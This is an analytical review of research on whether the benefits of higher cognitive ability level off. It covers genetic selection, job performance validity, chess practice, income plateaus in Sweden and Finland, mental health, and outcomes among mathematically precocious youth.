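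Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui compared 33 polygenic scores with family size in 409,629 people in Britain. People whose scores predicted more education, higher earnings and better health tended to have fewer children. The effects were several times larger among people with low incomes than among those with high incomes. Correcting for the unrepresentative sample increased the estimated effects by 48% on average. After the researchers allowed for age at first birth, 18 of the 33 associations among women changed sign, and variants linked to higher earnings tended to go with more children. *Schizophrenia risk and reproductive success*, which used the same British database, reports genetic correlations of −0.35 between education and number of children and 0.81 between education and age at first birth.

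The American results are mixed. Kong and colleagues cite a study of about 20,000 Americans born between 1931 and 1953 with results similar to theirs, but Kolk and Barclay mention another that found no such pattern. According to the Estonian paper, both men and women with more education had fewer children in a long-running Wisconsin study, but a genetic tendency towards education reduced family size only in men. The sex difference in Iceland was the opposite.

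### Selection over 10,000 years

DNA from ancient skeletons suggests that selection once favoured some of the same variants. Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026), in *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, analysed DNA from 15,836 ancient people from Europe and the Near East. Over 10,000 years, average polygenic scores rose by 0.74 SD for performance on intelligence tests, 0.63 SD for years of schooling and 1.12 SD for household income. Most of the change happened more than 2,000 years ago.

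Population structure is a serious concern because farmers and later herders repeatedly moved into Europe and mixed with the people already there. Akbari and colleagues therefore predicted each person's variants from their genetic relatedness to everyone else in the sample, and tested whether adding when the person lived improved the prediction. The score for height had a highly significant trend before this correction and none afterwards.

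The trend for schooling remained after this correction. It also appeared when the researchers used weights estimated in East Asians, whose population structure is unrelated to that of ancient Europe, and, though only weakly, when they used weights from family studies, which population structure doesn't affect. Akbari and colleagues concentrated on schooling because it had the largest samples, so the evidence for the intelligence score is less direct. *Ancient regulatory evolution shapes individual language abilities in present-day humans* also found a rising score for general cognition in 3,244 ancient people from the same region, but the two studies probably share many skeletons. By contrast, *Multivariate genome-wide association analysis of dyslexia and quantitative reading skill* found no overall selection on variants associated with dyslexia over the past 15,000 years.

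The traits that selection was acting on are much harder to identify. Intelligence tests and household incomes did not exist in the Stone Age, and a variant that helps pupils today may have spread for some other reason. Many of the variants that raised these three scores also reduce traits linked to type 2 diabetes, so selection may have been acting on metabolism. Akbari and colleagues found no trend in variants associated with brain volume, and the signals from the cognitive and non-cognitive parts of the schooling score did not differ significantly. Their results therefore don't show that people became more intelligent.

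The education score in Iceland has been falling about 16 times as fast as the ancient score rose on average. At that rate, it would take about 630 years to fall by as much as the ancient score rose. The comparison is rough, because the two studies used different scores and selection that changes direction always looks faster over decades than over millennia. But the reversal shows that the same variants can raise fitness in one society and lower it in another.

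### Longer lives without larger families

In Iceland, the genetic variants associated with having fewer children were also associated with longer life. Each additional SD of the education score raised the odds that an adult would still be alive at the end of the study by about 8%. These variants were harmful in terms of fitness, because the extra years came too late to make up for the children their carriers didn't have, though few people would call a longer life and more education harmful for that reason.

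The two relationships also differ in shape. Among Swedish men, the number of children practically stops rising at average ability, while among Scottish men the risk of death keeps falling into the top tenth. Both studies ranked people within their own generation, so this difference doesn't depend on how IQ points are spaced. Fitness and performance therefore have to be measured separately. Looking only at family size would make above-average ability seem worth almost nothing and miss its association with longer life and higher income. Nor can the value of ability to the people who have it be used to predict whether natural selection will make it more common.

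## Cognitive ability and performance at work

Psychologists have studied the link between cognitive ability and job performance for about a century, mostly to help employers decide whom to hire. In a typical study, they give workers a cognitive test, ask supervisors to rate their performance, and calculate the correlation between the scores and the ratings. Personnel researchers call this correlation the test's validity, and they now disagree about how strong it is. Few studies have examined the shape of the relationship, but one used data on about 170,000 people.

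### Three estimates of validity

For more than twenty years, the standard estimate of the correlation between cognitive ability and job performance was 0.51, from Schmidt and Hunter's *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods* (1998). It was based on data from the General Aptitude Test Battery (GATB), which American employment offices used when referring unemployed people to employers. In 2022 Paul Sackett and three other psychologists reanalysed twentieth-century research and got 0.31 (described in Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, 2023). *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (Sackett, Demeke and colleagues, 2023) then pooled 153 samples from this century, with 40,740 people, and got 0.22. The average correlation in these samples was 0.16 before any correction.

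Validity also varies between workplaces. According to Sackett and colleagues, the true correlations behind the average of 0.31 have an SD of 0.14, so about 80% of them should lie between 0.13 and 0.49. One possible reason they report for the lower figure in this century is that supervisors now give more weight to cooperation and less to the amount and quality of a person's own output, because fewer people work in manufacturing and more work in teams.

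### The dispute over range restriction

Researchers correct the raw correlations in two ways. Supervisors often disagree about the same worker, and this noise weakens the correlation, so researchers divide it by the square root of the ratings' reliability. They also correct for range restriction, because the people an employer hires usually vary less in ability than the people who applied. If r is the correlation among employees, and u is the SD of employees' test scores divided by the SD of applicants' scores, the correlation among applicants is

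R = (r/u) / √(1 − r² + r²/u²)

The estimate of 0.51 depends on a u of 0.67. If the reliability of the ratings is 0.60, correcting for unreliability raises a raw correlation of just under 0.29 to 0.37, and correcting for range restriction then raises it to 0.51.

A researcher can calculate u only in a predictive study, which tests applicants and later measures the performance of those who were hired. About 80% of studies are concurrent, which means they test current employees. The employer did not use that test to hire them, so their scores should vary almost as much as applicants' scores. Sackett and colleagues argue that earlier researchers applied u from predictive studies to concurrent ones as well, which made the correlations too large.

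If an employer hires the half of applicants who do best in an interview that correlates with ability at 0.50, the SD of ability among those hired is still 92% of the applicants' SD. In response to critics, Sackett and colleagues accept that range restriction can matter in a concurrent study if the employer hired at most a tenth of applicants and chose them by something that correlates with ability at more than 0.70. But at exactly 0.70, hiring the top tenth reduces the SD only to 77%, well above the 67% in the old correction.

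Cucina and Hayes, in *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring*, defend the old correction for range restriction. Because employment offices used the GATB to guide people towards many kinds of jobs, they think the right comparison group is the whole workforce, not the applicants for one job. They also cite a review of clerical jobs in which the raw correlation was 0.23 in predictive studies and 0.21 in concurrent ones. If range restriction were much more severe in predictive studies, their raw correlations should have been lower. But they concede that validity may be lower when an employer chooses among its own applicants and measures performance by supervisor ratings.

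An employer comparing applicants should therefore prefer the lower estimates, while someone interested in how much ability matters across the whole workforce has some reason to prefer a higher one. The dispute matters little for diminishing returns, because range restriction changes a correlation but not the slope of a straight line.

### Supervisor ratings and work samples

Cucina and Hayes's stronger objection is that supervisor ratings are a poor measure of performance. In a work sample, a worker carries out part of the job, such as repairing a radio, while a trained observer checks each step. Cucina and Hayes recalculated the results of a set of older studies and found that ability correlated at 0.49 with work samples but only 0.27 with supervisor ratings. Neither figure is corrected for range restriction. In another analysis, ratings and work samples correlated at only 0.20, or 0.35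 after correction.

Ability seems to improve performance mainly by helping people learn the job. *Cognitive Ability, Cognitive Aptitudes, Job Knowledge, and Job Performance* (Hunter, 1986) reports that in civilian jobs, job knowledge correlates at 0.80 with both ability and performance. Cucina and Hayes also cite a study of 26,097 trainees at ten US Navy schools, in which ability predicted training results with a validity of 0.55. Sackett and colleagues agree that ability is the best available predictor where training is long and expensive. They estimate that job knowledge tests, with a validity of 0.40, predict performance better than ability tests do, but scores on the two correlate at about 0.50, so an employer who tests knowledge is also partly testing ability.

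Sackett and colleagues offer another explanation for the high correlations with work samples, which is that most people try hard for an hour when someone is watching, so a work sample shows the best they can do. A supervisor's rating depends more on how people work on an ordinary day, when effort matters too. Cucina and Hayes doubt this because in Project A, a large US Army study, personality predicted soldiers' proficiency slightly better than it predicted their ratings. If everyone had been trying equally hard on the proficiency measures, personality should have predicted proficiency less well than ratings.

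The gap was even larger in Project A, where ability had a validity of 0.65 for general soldiering proficiency and 0.15 for ratings. However, the proficiency score included written tests of job knowledge, and people who do well on one written test tend to do well on others. The older comparison of 0.49 with 0.27 is therefore better evidence that ability affects what workers can do more than it affects what supervisors report.

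### What a validity of 0.31 means for one worker

If the relationship is linear and validity is 0.31, a worker one SD above average in ability should perform 0.31 SD above average. The table compares this with the other two estimates, assuming workers' IQs have the usual SD of 15.

| Validity | Expected performance of a worker with an IQ of 115 | Chance of outperforming a colleague with an IQ of 100 |
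|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 69th percentile | 66% |
| 0.31 | 62nd percentile | 59% |
| 0.22 | 59th percentile | 56% |

A manager who picks the higher-scoring of two applicants will therefore often get the worse worker, even if the highest estimate is correct. But the gains add up over many hires. Schmidt and Hunter put the SD of output in skilled jobs at 32% of the average worker's output. If ability is as closely related to output as to ratings, a validity of 0.31 means that each SD of ability adds about 10% to output. An employer who hires the top tenth of applicants by test score would get about 17% more output per worker than one who hires at random.

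### Looking for a plateau

This calculation assumes that the line is straight. *Too Much of a Good Thing* (2012) explains that employers make the same assumption when they rank applicants by score and hire from the top down. If performance stopped improving above some level of ability, an employer could hire anyone above that level without losing performance. Psychologists call the idea of such a threshold the "good enough" hypothesis, and the alternative "more is better". Malcolm Gladwell popularised the first in his 2008 book *Outliers*.

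In 1990 Coward and Sackett used 174 studies to test whether the relationship between workers' GATB scores and job performance was curved. They added squared and higher terms to the equation for a straight line, as biologists do when they estimate a quadratic selection gradient. They found significant curvature about as often as would be expected by chance. But the studies averaged only about 200 workers each, so a typical one would have included about five people with IQs above 130, and a plateau among them could easily have gone unnoticed.

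Arneson, Sackett and Beatty used much larger samples in *Ability-performance relationships in education and employment settings* (2011). Their four data sets covered 170,286 people, according to NeoAcademic's *Gladwell Was Wrong* (2011). In the largest, they compared the SAT scores and first-year grades of more than 150,000 students who entered 110 American colleges in 2006. Two others followed school pupils into college. In the fourth, they compared test scores with job performance for more than 5,000 soldiers in Project A.

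The researchers first checked that the most able people were not bunched at the tests' maximum scores. They then fitted a flexible curve to each data set, tested for curvature across the whole range, and repeated the test among people more than one SD above average. Finally, they divided each range into four parts, at one SD below average, the average and one SD above, and compared the slopes in each part.

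In all four datasets, performance rose with ability across the whole range, usually more steeply at the top than at the bottom. The steeper slope depends on how the test-makers spaced the scores, so it is weak evidence of increasing returns. The evidence against a plateau is stronger, because changing the spacing can't turn a flat section into a rising one. The result is also more convincing because college students can't do better than straight As, which should flatten the curve at the top.

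The evidence is much better for students than for workers. If scores follow a bell curve, about 24,000 of the college students were more than one SD above average, which is enough to estimate their slope to within about 0.03 SD of grades per SD of ability. Only about 800 of the soldiers would have been that far above average, and their margin of error would be about 0.14. If the true slope was 0.30, the soldiers' data would be enough to distinguish it from a flat line, but not reliably from a slope of 0.20. These data also include too few people with IQs above about 145 to show what happens in that range.

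### Job complexity

A very able cashier can scan groceries only slightly faster than an average one, while a very able engineer may solve a problem her colleagues cannot. Schmidt and Hunter put the correlation between ability test scores and job performance at 0.23 in completely unskilled jobs, 0.51 in jobs of medium complexity and 0.58 in professional and managerial jobs. These figures include the disputed correction for range restriction, so they may all be too high, but the correction alone is unlikely to explain the difference between simple and complex jobs.

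Workers' output also varies more in complex jobs, with an SD of about 19% of average output in unskilled work and 48% in professional and managerial work. With Schmidt and Hunter's validities, one more SD of ability adds about 4% to output in an unskilled job and 28% in a professional one. Even if validity were 0.31 in both, the gain would be 6% in the unskilled job and 15% in the professional one.

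*General mental ability in the world of work* (2004) reports that ability predicts both the level of occupation people reach and how well they perform in it. The most able people therefore tend to hold the jobs in which ability makes the most difference, so returns to ability could increase across the workforce even if they were constant within every job. However, someone stuck in a simple job may get little from high ability that would be valuable elsewhere.

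Cucina and Hayes challenge the recent estimates by arguing that American work has become more complex since the 1970s, so validity should have risen, not fallen from 0.51 to 0.31 and then to 0.23, the figure available for this century when they wrote. They also find it odd that ability would predict job performance less well than reasoning ability predicted handgun accuracy in a study of 14,892 people, where the correlation was 0.27. But if supervisors now care more about cooperation, ability could matter more for the technical part of a job while its correlation with overall ratings falls. Comparing old and new studies that used work samples would be a fairer test.

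### Years of experience

If able people mainly learn faster, their advantage might disappear once everyone has had time to learn. Psychologists call this the convergence hypothesis. Suppose two workers' skill levels both approach 100, reaching 100(1 − e^(−kt)) after t years, where k is 0.5 for the faster learner and 0.25 for the slower one.

| Years in the job | Faster learner | Slower learner | Gap |
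|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39 | 22 | 17 |
| 2 | 63 | 39 | 24 |
| 4 | 86 | 63 | 23 |
| 12 | 100 | 95 | 5 |

The gap in performance between workers of higher and lower ability widens at first, stays about the same for a few years and then closes. If ability also raises the level a worker can eventually reach, some of the gap will be permanent.

*The validity of general cognitive ability predicting job-specific performance is stable* examined the question in 31 American military occupations, with about 10,000 people. Ability predicted performance about equally well at every level of experience, so there was little sign of convergence. Time in service still predicted performance better than ability did in many jobs, especially in the Navy and Air Force. However, many people leave the military after a few years, and in the table above the gap barely changes between the second year and the fourth.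 The result is therefore good evidence against rapid convergence, but weaker evidence about what happens over a thirty-year career.

### Chess players over 22 years

Researchers can follow chess players for much longer, because tournament players have a rating that changes with their results. Average club players are rated about 1,600 and grandmasters 2,500 or more. The Elo rating system also avoids part of the scale problem, because equal differences in rating have the same meaning at every level, unlike equal differences in grades or supervisor ratings. A player rated 100 points above her opponent should score about 64% of the available points, counting a draw as half a point, whether the two are beginners or masters.

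Vaci, Edelsbrunner and colleagues (2019), in *The joint influence of intelligence and practice on skill development*, followed 90 Austrian tournament chess players. The players had taken an intelligence test in 2003 or 2004, and the researchers collected their ratings for every half-year from 1994 to 2016. They measured practice by the number of tournament games each person played per year. They fitted a flexible model that let the effect of practice change with age and with numerical intelligence, the ability most closely related to playing strength.

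Players with higher intelligence gained more from the same amount of practice. They improved faster, reached a higher peak and held off decline better in old age. If this is right, practice widens the gap between more and less able players. But Roland Grabner, one of the researchers, told Medical Xpress (2019) that intelligence is no substitute for practice.

In *Do Chess Players and Scientists Need Intelligence?* (Wiesend, 2022), the statistician Bruno Wiesend objects that the analysis treated about 20 observations of each player as if they came from 20 different people. If a player's rating hardly changed from year to year, those observations would contain little more information than one, and the true margins of error would be more than four times as wide. Strong players also tend to play more games, so a model that ignores lasting differences between players can make it look as if the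 extra games caused their strength.

To demonstrate this, Wiesend applied the same kind of model to 90 randomly chosen German players and found a large benefit from playing more games. When he gave each player an individual curve, the benefit disappeared in adults. This kind of model can therefore produce a benefit from practice that isn't real. But he had no intelligence scores for the German players, so his analysis can't show whether intelligence would still have changed the benefit of practice among the Austrians.

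The data have other weaknesses. The Austrian players volunteered after seeing announcements at clubs and tournaments, and their numerical scores formed two clusters, around 98 and 126. Inverse reports that the researchers also had no data on informal study or the age at which players took up chess. If the more intelligent players studied more, their extra progress would have appeared in the model as an effect of the games they played. The study is therefore only weak evidence that practice widens the gap.

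A meta-analysis of 19 studies, with about 1,800 people in all according to MSUToday, found that more intelligent people tend to be better chess players. The link was stronger among young and less skilled players than among older and stronger ones, as PsyPost's *Study links chess skill with numerical, visuospatial and verbal intelligence* (2016) reports. Long practice may let people work around the limits of their ability. Another possible explanation is range restriction, meaning that strong players differ less in intelligence because people who become very good at chess tend to be fairly intelligent. *Does Far Transfer Exist?* reports that chess players score about half a standard deviation higher than non-players on cognitive tests.

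The clearest case of ability seeming not to matter is in *Does Chess Need Intelligence?*, by Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet. Among 23 of the best young players in the study, the more intelligent tended to be slightly worse at chess. With only 23 children, however, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.41 to be statistically significant. The more intelligent children had also practised less. A child can get into an elite group through high ability or a lot of practice, so ability looks less useful within the group than it is. The same happens in a school that admits pupils for either ability or determination.

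Practice does not remove the differences between players either. *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?* (Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald, 2020) describes a survey of 90 members of a Buenos Aires chess club, in which hours of serious practice correlated with rating at 0.42. One player needed about 3,000 hours to become a master, and another needed more than 23,000. Ability may explain part of this difference, but so may good coaching, an early start or errors in recalling how much they practised.

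## Income, health and other life outcomes across the range of ability

Pay, health and happiness depend on much more than how well people do their jobs, so returns to ability could level off in the rest of life even if they continue at work. In *The IQ Threshold Hypothesis*, Stewart-Williams describes the popular view that a higher IQ brings no further achievement beyond a certain point, usually put at 120 but sometimes at 100. About one person in eleven has an IQ above 120 and half the population has one above 100, so differences in ability would stop mattering for far more people if the lower threshold were right.

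The essayist Nassim Nicholas Taleb has argued for something close to the second version. *Does IQ predict outcomes only on the "left" side* (Erceg, Greenberg and Cobeta, 2024) tested this by dividing survey participants into three IQ groups and correlating IQ with various outcomes within each. For personal income, the correlation was −0.04 below an IQ of 92, 0.01 between 92 and 108, and 0.08 above 108, so ability predicted income slightly better at the top. The only large difference in Taleb's favour was in how good an employee people said they were, which correlated with IQ at 0.46 in the lowest group and about 0.05 in the others.

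This is weak evidence either way. The middle group covers only 16 IQ points, so its correlations would be smaller than those of the other two groups even if every relationship were linear. The employee result may also come from careless answers. Someone who answers the survey at random will get a low IQ score and a middling score as an employee, which is well below how most people rate themselves.

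### Four cohorts and 48,558 people

The largest direct test is *Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?* (Brown, Wai and Chabris, 2021), which used data from four long-running studies that measured ability in youth and followed people into adulthood. The studies, with 48,558 participants in total, were the Wisconsin Longitudinal Study, the 1970 British Cohort Study and the two US National Longitudinal Surveys of Youth, which began in 1979 and 1997.

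For each outcome, Brown and colleagues compared a straight line with a curve that included a squared term, and measured how much more of the variation the curve explained. They treated anything under 1% as negligible and checked whether each curve reappeared in other cohorts or in later waves of the same survey. Higher ability went with better results on most measures of education, work, health and social life. The straight lines explained between 0.2% and 25.6% of the variation on average, depending on the outcome, and the squared term added an average of 0.1%. A few curves were larger, but most of those did not reappear. The researchers concluded that there was no threshold and practically no outcome for which high ability did harm.

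In *Lack of measurement invariance in mental health assessment across intelligence levels*, Czerwiński, Konarski and Atroszko (2025) object to the 1% criterion because a bend in the curve at high ability has little effect on the results for a whole sample, even if it matters a great deal to the people it affects.

A calculation supports them. Suppose an outcome rises linearly with ability up to some IQ and is flat above that. The table gives the extra variation that a squared term would explain if ability is normally distributed.

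| IQ at which the outcome goes flat | Overall correlation of 0.3 | Overall correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.9% | 8.0% |
| 120 | 0.15% | 0.41% |
| 130 | 0.01% | 0.04% |

These results are strong evidence against a threshold at 100 for any outcome that ability predicts reasonably well, because such a threshold would be obvious. But a complete plateau above 120 would count as negligible under the 1% criterion, even with an overall correlation of 0.5. It would still matter to the people affected. With an overall correlation of 0.3, someone with an IQ of 145 would end up about half an SD below what a straight line would predict.

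A better test is to estimate the slope only among people with IQs above 120. An average cohort in this research has about 12,000 members, of whom about 1,100 are above 120 if the cohort is representative. Their slope would have a margin of error of about 0.14 SD of the outcome per SD of ability, small enough to distinguish a typical slope of 0.3 from a flat line. Above 130, an average cohort has fewer than 300 people, and the margin grows to about 0.34. All four cohorts together have only about 65 people above 145, too few to estimate the slope reliably in that range.

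### Swedish top earners

A study of Swedish men seems to contradict these results. In *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023) linked the ability tests that about 59,000 men took before military service to their wages over 11 years around the age of 40. They calculated the men's average ability at each level of pay. Average ability rose clearly with pay up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at roughly one SD above the population mean, or IQ 115. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them.

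The researchers found a similar but less pronounced plateau for occupational prestige. Linköping University (2023) reports that differences in prestige between accountants, doctors, lawyers, professors, judges and members of parliament were unrelated to differences in their ability.

Keuschnigg and colleagues had predicted the plateau for two reasons. Well-off families can help their children into the best-paid jobs, and an early lucky break can lead to further opportunities, so small initial differences between people grow. According to a University of Amsterdam press release (2023), the results may not hold for women, other countries or abilities that the test didn't measure.

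The Swedish graph shows the average ability of people at each income. Returns to ability are measured by the average income of people at each level of ability, which can keep rising even if the graph levels off. The graph therefore does not show that ability above IQ 115 has no effect on pay.

### How both findings can be true

Suppose half the population has an ability that adds d to the logarithm of income, which multiplies income by e^d. Luck also raises or lowers the logarithm of income. It follows a Laplace distribution with scale s, so for each additional s of good luck, the number of people who have that much falls by a factor of e, or about 2.7.

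Let y be log income, measured from the median for people without the ability. Someone with the ability needs luck of y − d to reach y, and someone without it needs luck of y. For incomes above d, the odds that an earner has the ability are

e^(−(y−d)/s) / e^(−y/s) = e^(d/s)

The formula no longer contains income. To reach a given income, a person without the ability needs d more luck than a person with it, and that much extra luck is rarer by the same factor whether the income is high or enormous.

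The table assumes that d and s are both 0.5 and that the median income without the ability is €30,000. The ability then raises anyone's income by 65%, and the plateau starts at about €49,500. Because d = s, the odds that an earner above that point has the ability are e to 1, so 73% of those earners have it.

| Yearly income | Share of earners who have the ability |
|---|---|
| €20,000 | 27% |
| €30,000 | 27% |
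| €38,500 | 50% |
| €50,000 | 73% |
| €100,000 | 73% |
| €500,000 | 73% |

Ability is worth just as much to the rich as to everyone else. Someone with the ability is 2.7 times as likely to earn over €100,000 as someone without it (12% compared with 4.5%), and also 2.7 times as likely to earn over €500,000. But a researcher who looked only at people earning more than €50,000 would find no relationship between ability and income.

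If ability instead follows a bell curve and each SD adds d, the average ability of high earners levels off at d/s SDs above the mean. When d = s, that is one SD, as in Sweden. But the average among very high earners would also approach one SD above the mean if ability added nothing to income above an IQ of about 105 and luck followed a bell curve. We therefore can't tell from the Swedish plateau whether returns to ability stop, continue or diminish.

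How able the highest earners are depends on how common extreme luck is. If luck follows a bell curve, extreme luck is very rare, so average ability keeps rising with income. If extreme luck is more common than in the Laplace example, the extra d matters less and less at very high incomes, and the share of people with the ability falls back towards 50%. The best-paid people would then be less able on average than those just below them, even though the ability still raises the income of everyone who has it by the same percentage.

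Denrell and Liu (2012), in *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability*, showed that this can also happen when success breeds further success. In their model, the most successful are often moderately skilled people who had early luck, because moderately skilled people far outnumber exceptionally skilled ones. This is a good reason not to infer great intelligence from great wealth, but it isn't evidence that great intelligence is useless for getting rich.

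### Finnish men, examined both ways

*On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (Terviö, 2023) uses similar Finnish records to calculate both averages. It compares conscripts' test scores with their average earnings between the ages of 35 and 45. Even the most restrictive sample, which included only men with complete records, contained 336,000 men.

Average earnings in Finland rose with ability at every percentile. The top percentile contains more than 3,000 men, all with the equivalent of an IQ above about 135, so earnings do not stop rising at an IQ of 120. The increase was steeper near the top, but a plot against percentiles would also look steeper there if earnings rose by the same amount with each IQ point.

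Average ability at each level of earnings looked almost the same in Finland as in Sweden up to about the 90th percentile of earnings. Above that, it levelled off in Sweden but rose more steeply in Finland. On average, Finns at the 80th percentile of earnings were at the 60th percentile of ability, those at the 90th percentile of earnings were at the 68th, and those in the top 1% of earners were at the 80th.

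Even so, income was a poor guide to any one man's ability. A man at the 10th percentile of earnings who scored higher than three quarters of the men at that level would have scored slightly above the median for men at the 80th percentile.

Terviö calls the difference between the countries a mystery. One possible cause is the definition of income. The blog Wash Park Prophet (2023) suggests that wages may be a bad measure at the top, where people can take their income as profits from companies they own. But leaving out entrepreneurial income made little difference to the Finnish results. Or some future high earners may have tried less hard on the Swedish test, which men took before their service began.

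The samples also differ. Keuschnigg and colleagues began with 670,203 men who entered the labour market between 1991 and 2003, but only 59,387 met all their requirements, including 11 years of records around age 40. If those requirements excluded different kinds of men at different levels of pay, they could have changed the shape of the relationship between ability and pay among top earners.

In the Finnish data, Statistics Finland replaces each wage in the top 1% with the median of that group, which affects almost 90% of the yearly wages of the top percentile of earners. Terviö's results therefore can't show whether ability falls among the very highest paid, and he describes his paper as a preliminary first draft. The paper is still much better evidence on the IQ 120 claim than the Swedish study, because it includes the average that the claim is about.

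Swedish data are also evidence against Taleb's claim that ability matters only at the low end. Lindqvist and Vestman (2011), in *The Labor Market Returns to Cognitive and Noncognitive Ability*, used military records in which a psychologist had interviewed each man and assessed his noncognitive ability. Men who were unemployed or had very low earnings tended to lack noncognitive rather than cognitive ability. Among skilled workers, cognitive ability predicted wages better than noncognitive ability did.

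### Pay within an occupation

Some studies do find diminishing returns. Ganzach, Gotlibobski and colleagues (2013), in *General Mental Ability and pay*, analysed the hourly pay of 4,591 full-time workers in an American survey that began in 1979. They used the logarithm of pay and let the effect of ability vary with job complexity.

The slope in their equation is

0.146 − 0.062z + 0.052k

where z is ability and k is job complexity, both in SDs from the mean. In a job of average complexity, an extra SD of ability is worth roughly 23% more pay at an IQ of 85, 16% at 100 and 9% at 115. These are steeply diminishing returns. In more complex jobs, however, ability is worth more at every level. For someone with an IQ of 115 whose job is one SD more complex than average, the slope is 0.136, nearly the same as for an average person in an average job.

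More able people tend to have more complex jobs. When Ganzach and colleagues left out the term that lets returns vary with job complexity, the coefficient on squared ability shrank from −0.031 to −0.010, which was not statistically significant. The curvature therefore suggests only that extra ability raises pay less and less among workers in equally complex jobs, but moving into a more complex job is one of the main ways that ability raises pay.

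The researchers attribute the curve to a level of ability above which more ability adds nothing to performance, but a squared term can't distinguish a threshold from a gradual bend. They also excluded anyone more than 2.5 standard deviations from the mean on any variable, which removed everyone with an IQ above about 137 and the very highest-paid people. Their data come from one of the four cohorts in which Brown and colleagues found negligible curvature, so the two studies differ mainly in which variables they held constant.

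Ganzach and colleagues found some independent support for diminishing returns in Coward and Sackett's older analysis of job performance, in which the squared terms were negative more often than positive. A slight curve could easily produce that pattern across many small samples, but it would have to be very slight to be consistent with the large studies that found no curve.

### Savings and debt

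The relationship between ability and wealth depends on how researchers measure wealth. *Childhood cognitive ability has complex links with later financial well-being* (2023), a press summary, describes research by Joe Gladstone and Jenna Barrett on 5,858 members of the British Cohort Study. They compared members' ability at age 10 with several aspects of their adult finances, adjusting for childhood social class and current income.

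People with higher ability had more savings and were more likely to own investments. Both relationships were linear for most of the population and curved only at very high and very low ability. Stress about money fell linearly as ability rose. Debt was highest among people of average ability and lower toward both ends of the range.

Of these results, only the one for debt has a peak, which rescaling the ability scores couldn't remove. But debt is a poor measure of how well someone is doing. A person may have none because she is rich or because no bank will lend to her, and someone with a large mortgage may also own a valuable house. The bends in savings and investments are harder to interpret because only about 130 people in a representative sample of this size have an IQ above 130, and because a curve for the share of people who own investments has to flatten as it approaches 0% or 100%.

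Adjusting for current income also removes one of the main ways ability could make people wealthier, so the result is closer to a measure of how people of different ability manage the same income. Gladstone and Barrett used another of the four cohorts that Brown and colleagues analysed, so their curves still need testing on different people.

### Mental health

A downside to high ability seems most plausible in mental health. Very able people may find it hard to meet others like themselves, and teachers and classmates may treat them differently. In *Mental health of intellectually gifted individuals*, Czerwiński (2024) tested whether the relationship between ability and mental health changes direction at some level of ability. The study used data from up to 7,984 members of the British Cohort Study, who took ability tests at age 10 and answered questions about their mental health at various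 ages between 16 and 50. Curves generally fitted the results better than straight lines.

Czerwiński, Konarski and Atroszko then looked at the two American surveys. Among 8,474 people in the older one, symptoms of depression became less common as IQ rose to about 132 in men and 126 in women, and more common above that. Among 6,472 people in the newer one, psychological distress was lowest at an IQ of about 115 in men and 123 in women. The squared terms explained between 0.3% and 0.8% of the variation, too little to meet the 1% criterion.

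Very able people can be above the turning point and still have mental health at least as good as average. The fitted curve for depression in men is symmetrical around an IQ of 132, so a man at 147 is as likely to have symptoms as a man at 117, and both are less likely to have them than a man at 100. This may explain why most studies that compare gifted people with everyone else find equal or better mental health among the gifted. The curve for distress in men returns to the average at an IQ of 130, but only because the curve is assumed to be symmetrical. When the researchers fitted separate lines on each side of the turning point, distress in men did not rise significantly on the upper side.

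More seriously, the questionnaires don't seem to measure the same thing at every level of ability. Czerwiński and colleagues estimated that, for most questions, answers varied less strongly with underlying depression or distress among more able people. This can make the line relating ability to questionnaire scores bend even if the relationship between ability and depression itself is straight. The researchers therefore concluded that they couldn't answer their original question. Their criticism applies equally to straight-line results, including those that Brown and colleagues found for mental health in the same two surveys.

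Studies of diagnosed illness avoid part of this problem, although doctors may also misread the symptoms of very able patients. Czerwiński and colleagues cite research on more than a million Swedish men in which the relationship between ability and bipolar disorder changed direction at high ability. A sample that large should include over 20,000 men with IQs above 130, so the research is better evidence of a real turning point than any of the questionnaire studies. But the finding concerns one uncommon illness, and a higher risk of it is compatible with better health for most very able people.

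## Science, creativity and leadership at the highest levels of ability

The four cohorts that Brown and colleagues analysed include only about 65 people with IQs above 145, so researchers studying the top of the range have to seek such people out. The psychologist Julian Stanley did this when he founded the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth (SMPY) in the United States in 1971. Its participants are now old enough for researchers to compare their whole careers.

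### Testing 12-year-olds with a college entrance exam

Very able 12-year-olds would reach the maximum score on a test made for their age, so SMPY used the SAT, which American students normally take at 17 or 18. According to *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise*, the study has more than 5,000 participants in five cohorts. Participants in four of the cohorts took the SAT at about age 12, and the fifth cohort consists of graduate students in science and engineering.

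According to Lubinski and Benbow's *Intellectual Precocity* (2021), a 12-year-old who scored 500 out of 800 on the mathematical half of the test was in the top 1 in 200 for her age, and one who scored 700 was in the top 1 in 10,000. If the same children had waited until 17, nearly all would have scored close to the maximum.

### The top and bottom quarters of the top 1%

Lubinski and Benbow describe a comparison of more than 2,300 participants in the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth (SMPY), all in the top 1% of ability. They were divided into quarters by their total SAT score at 13 and followed for over 25 years. Under 2% of the general population earn a doctorate and about 1% hold a patent. The bottom quarter far exceeded these rates, and the top quarter did better still. If higher ability made no difference above an IQ of 120, all four quarters would have been equally likely to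 succeed, because the top 1% begins at about 135.

RIOT IQ's *Is Very High Intelligence More Beneficial Than Moderately High Intelligence?* gives odds ratios comparing the top quarter with the bottom quarter: 3.56 for doctorates, 3.01 for patents, 2.31 for an income in the top 5%, and between 4.55 and 4.97 for literary and scholarly publications. The article describes these figures as "times more likely", which overstates the differences. The odds of an outcome are the share of people who achieve it divided by the share who don't, so these odds ratios are larger than the ratios of the two groups' shares, especially for common outcomes. The table shows what the odds ratios would mean if the bottom quarter had the rates in the third column, which are assumed for illustration.

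| Outcome | Odds ratio | Bottom quarter (assumed) | Top quarter (implied) | Ratio of the shares | Extra achievers per 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorate | 3.56 | 20% | 47% | 2.4 | 27 |
| Income in the top 5% | 2.31 | 10% | 20% | 2.0 | 10 |
| Patent | 3.01 | 5% | 14% | 2.7 | 9 |

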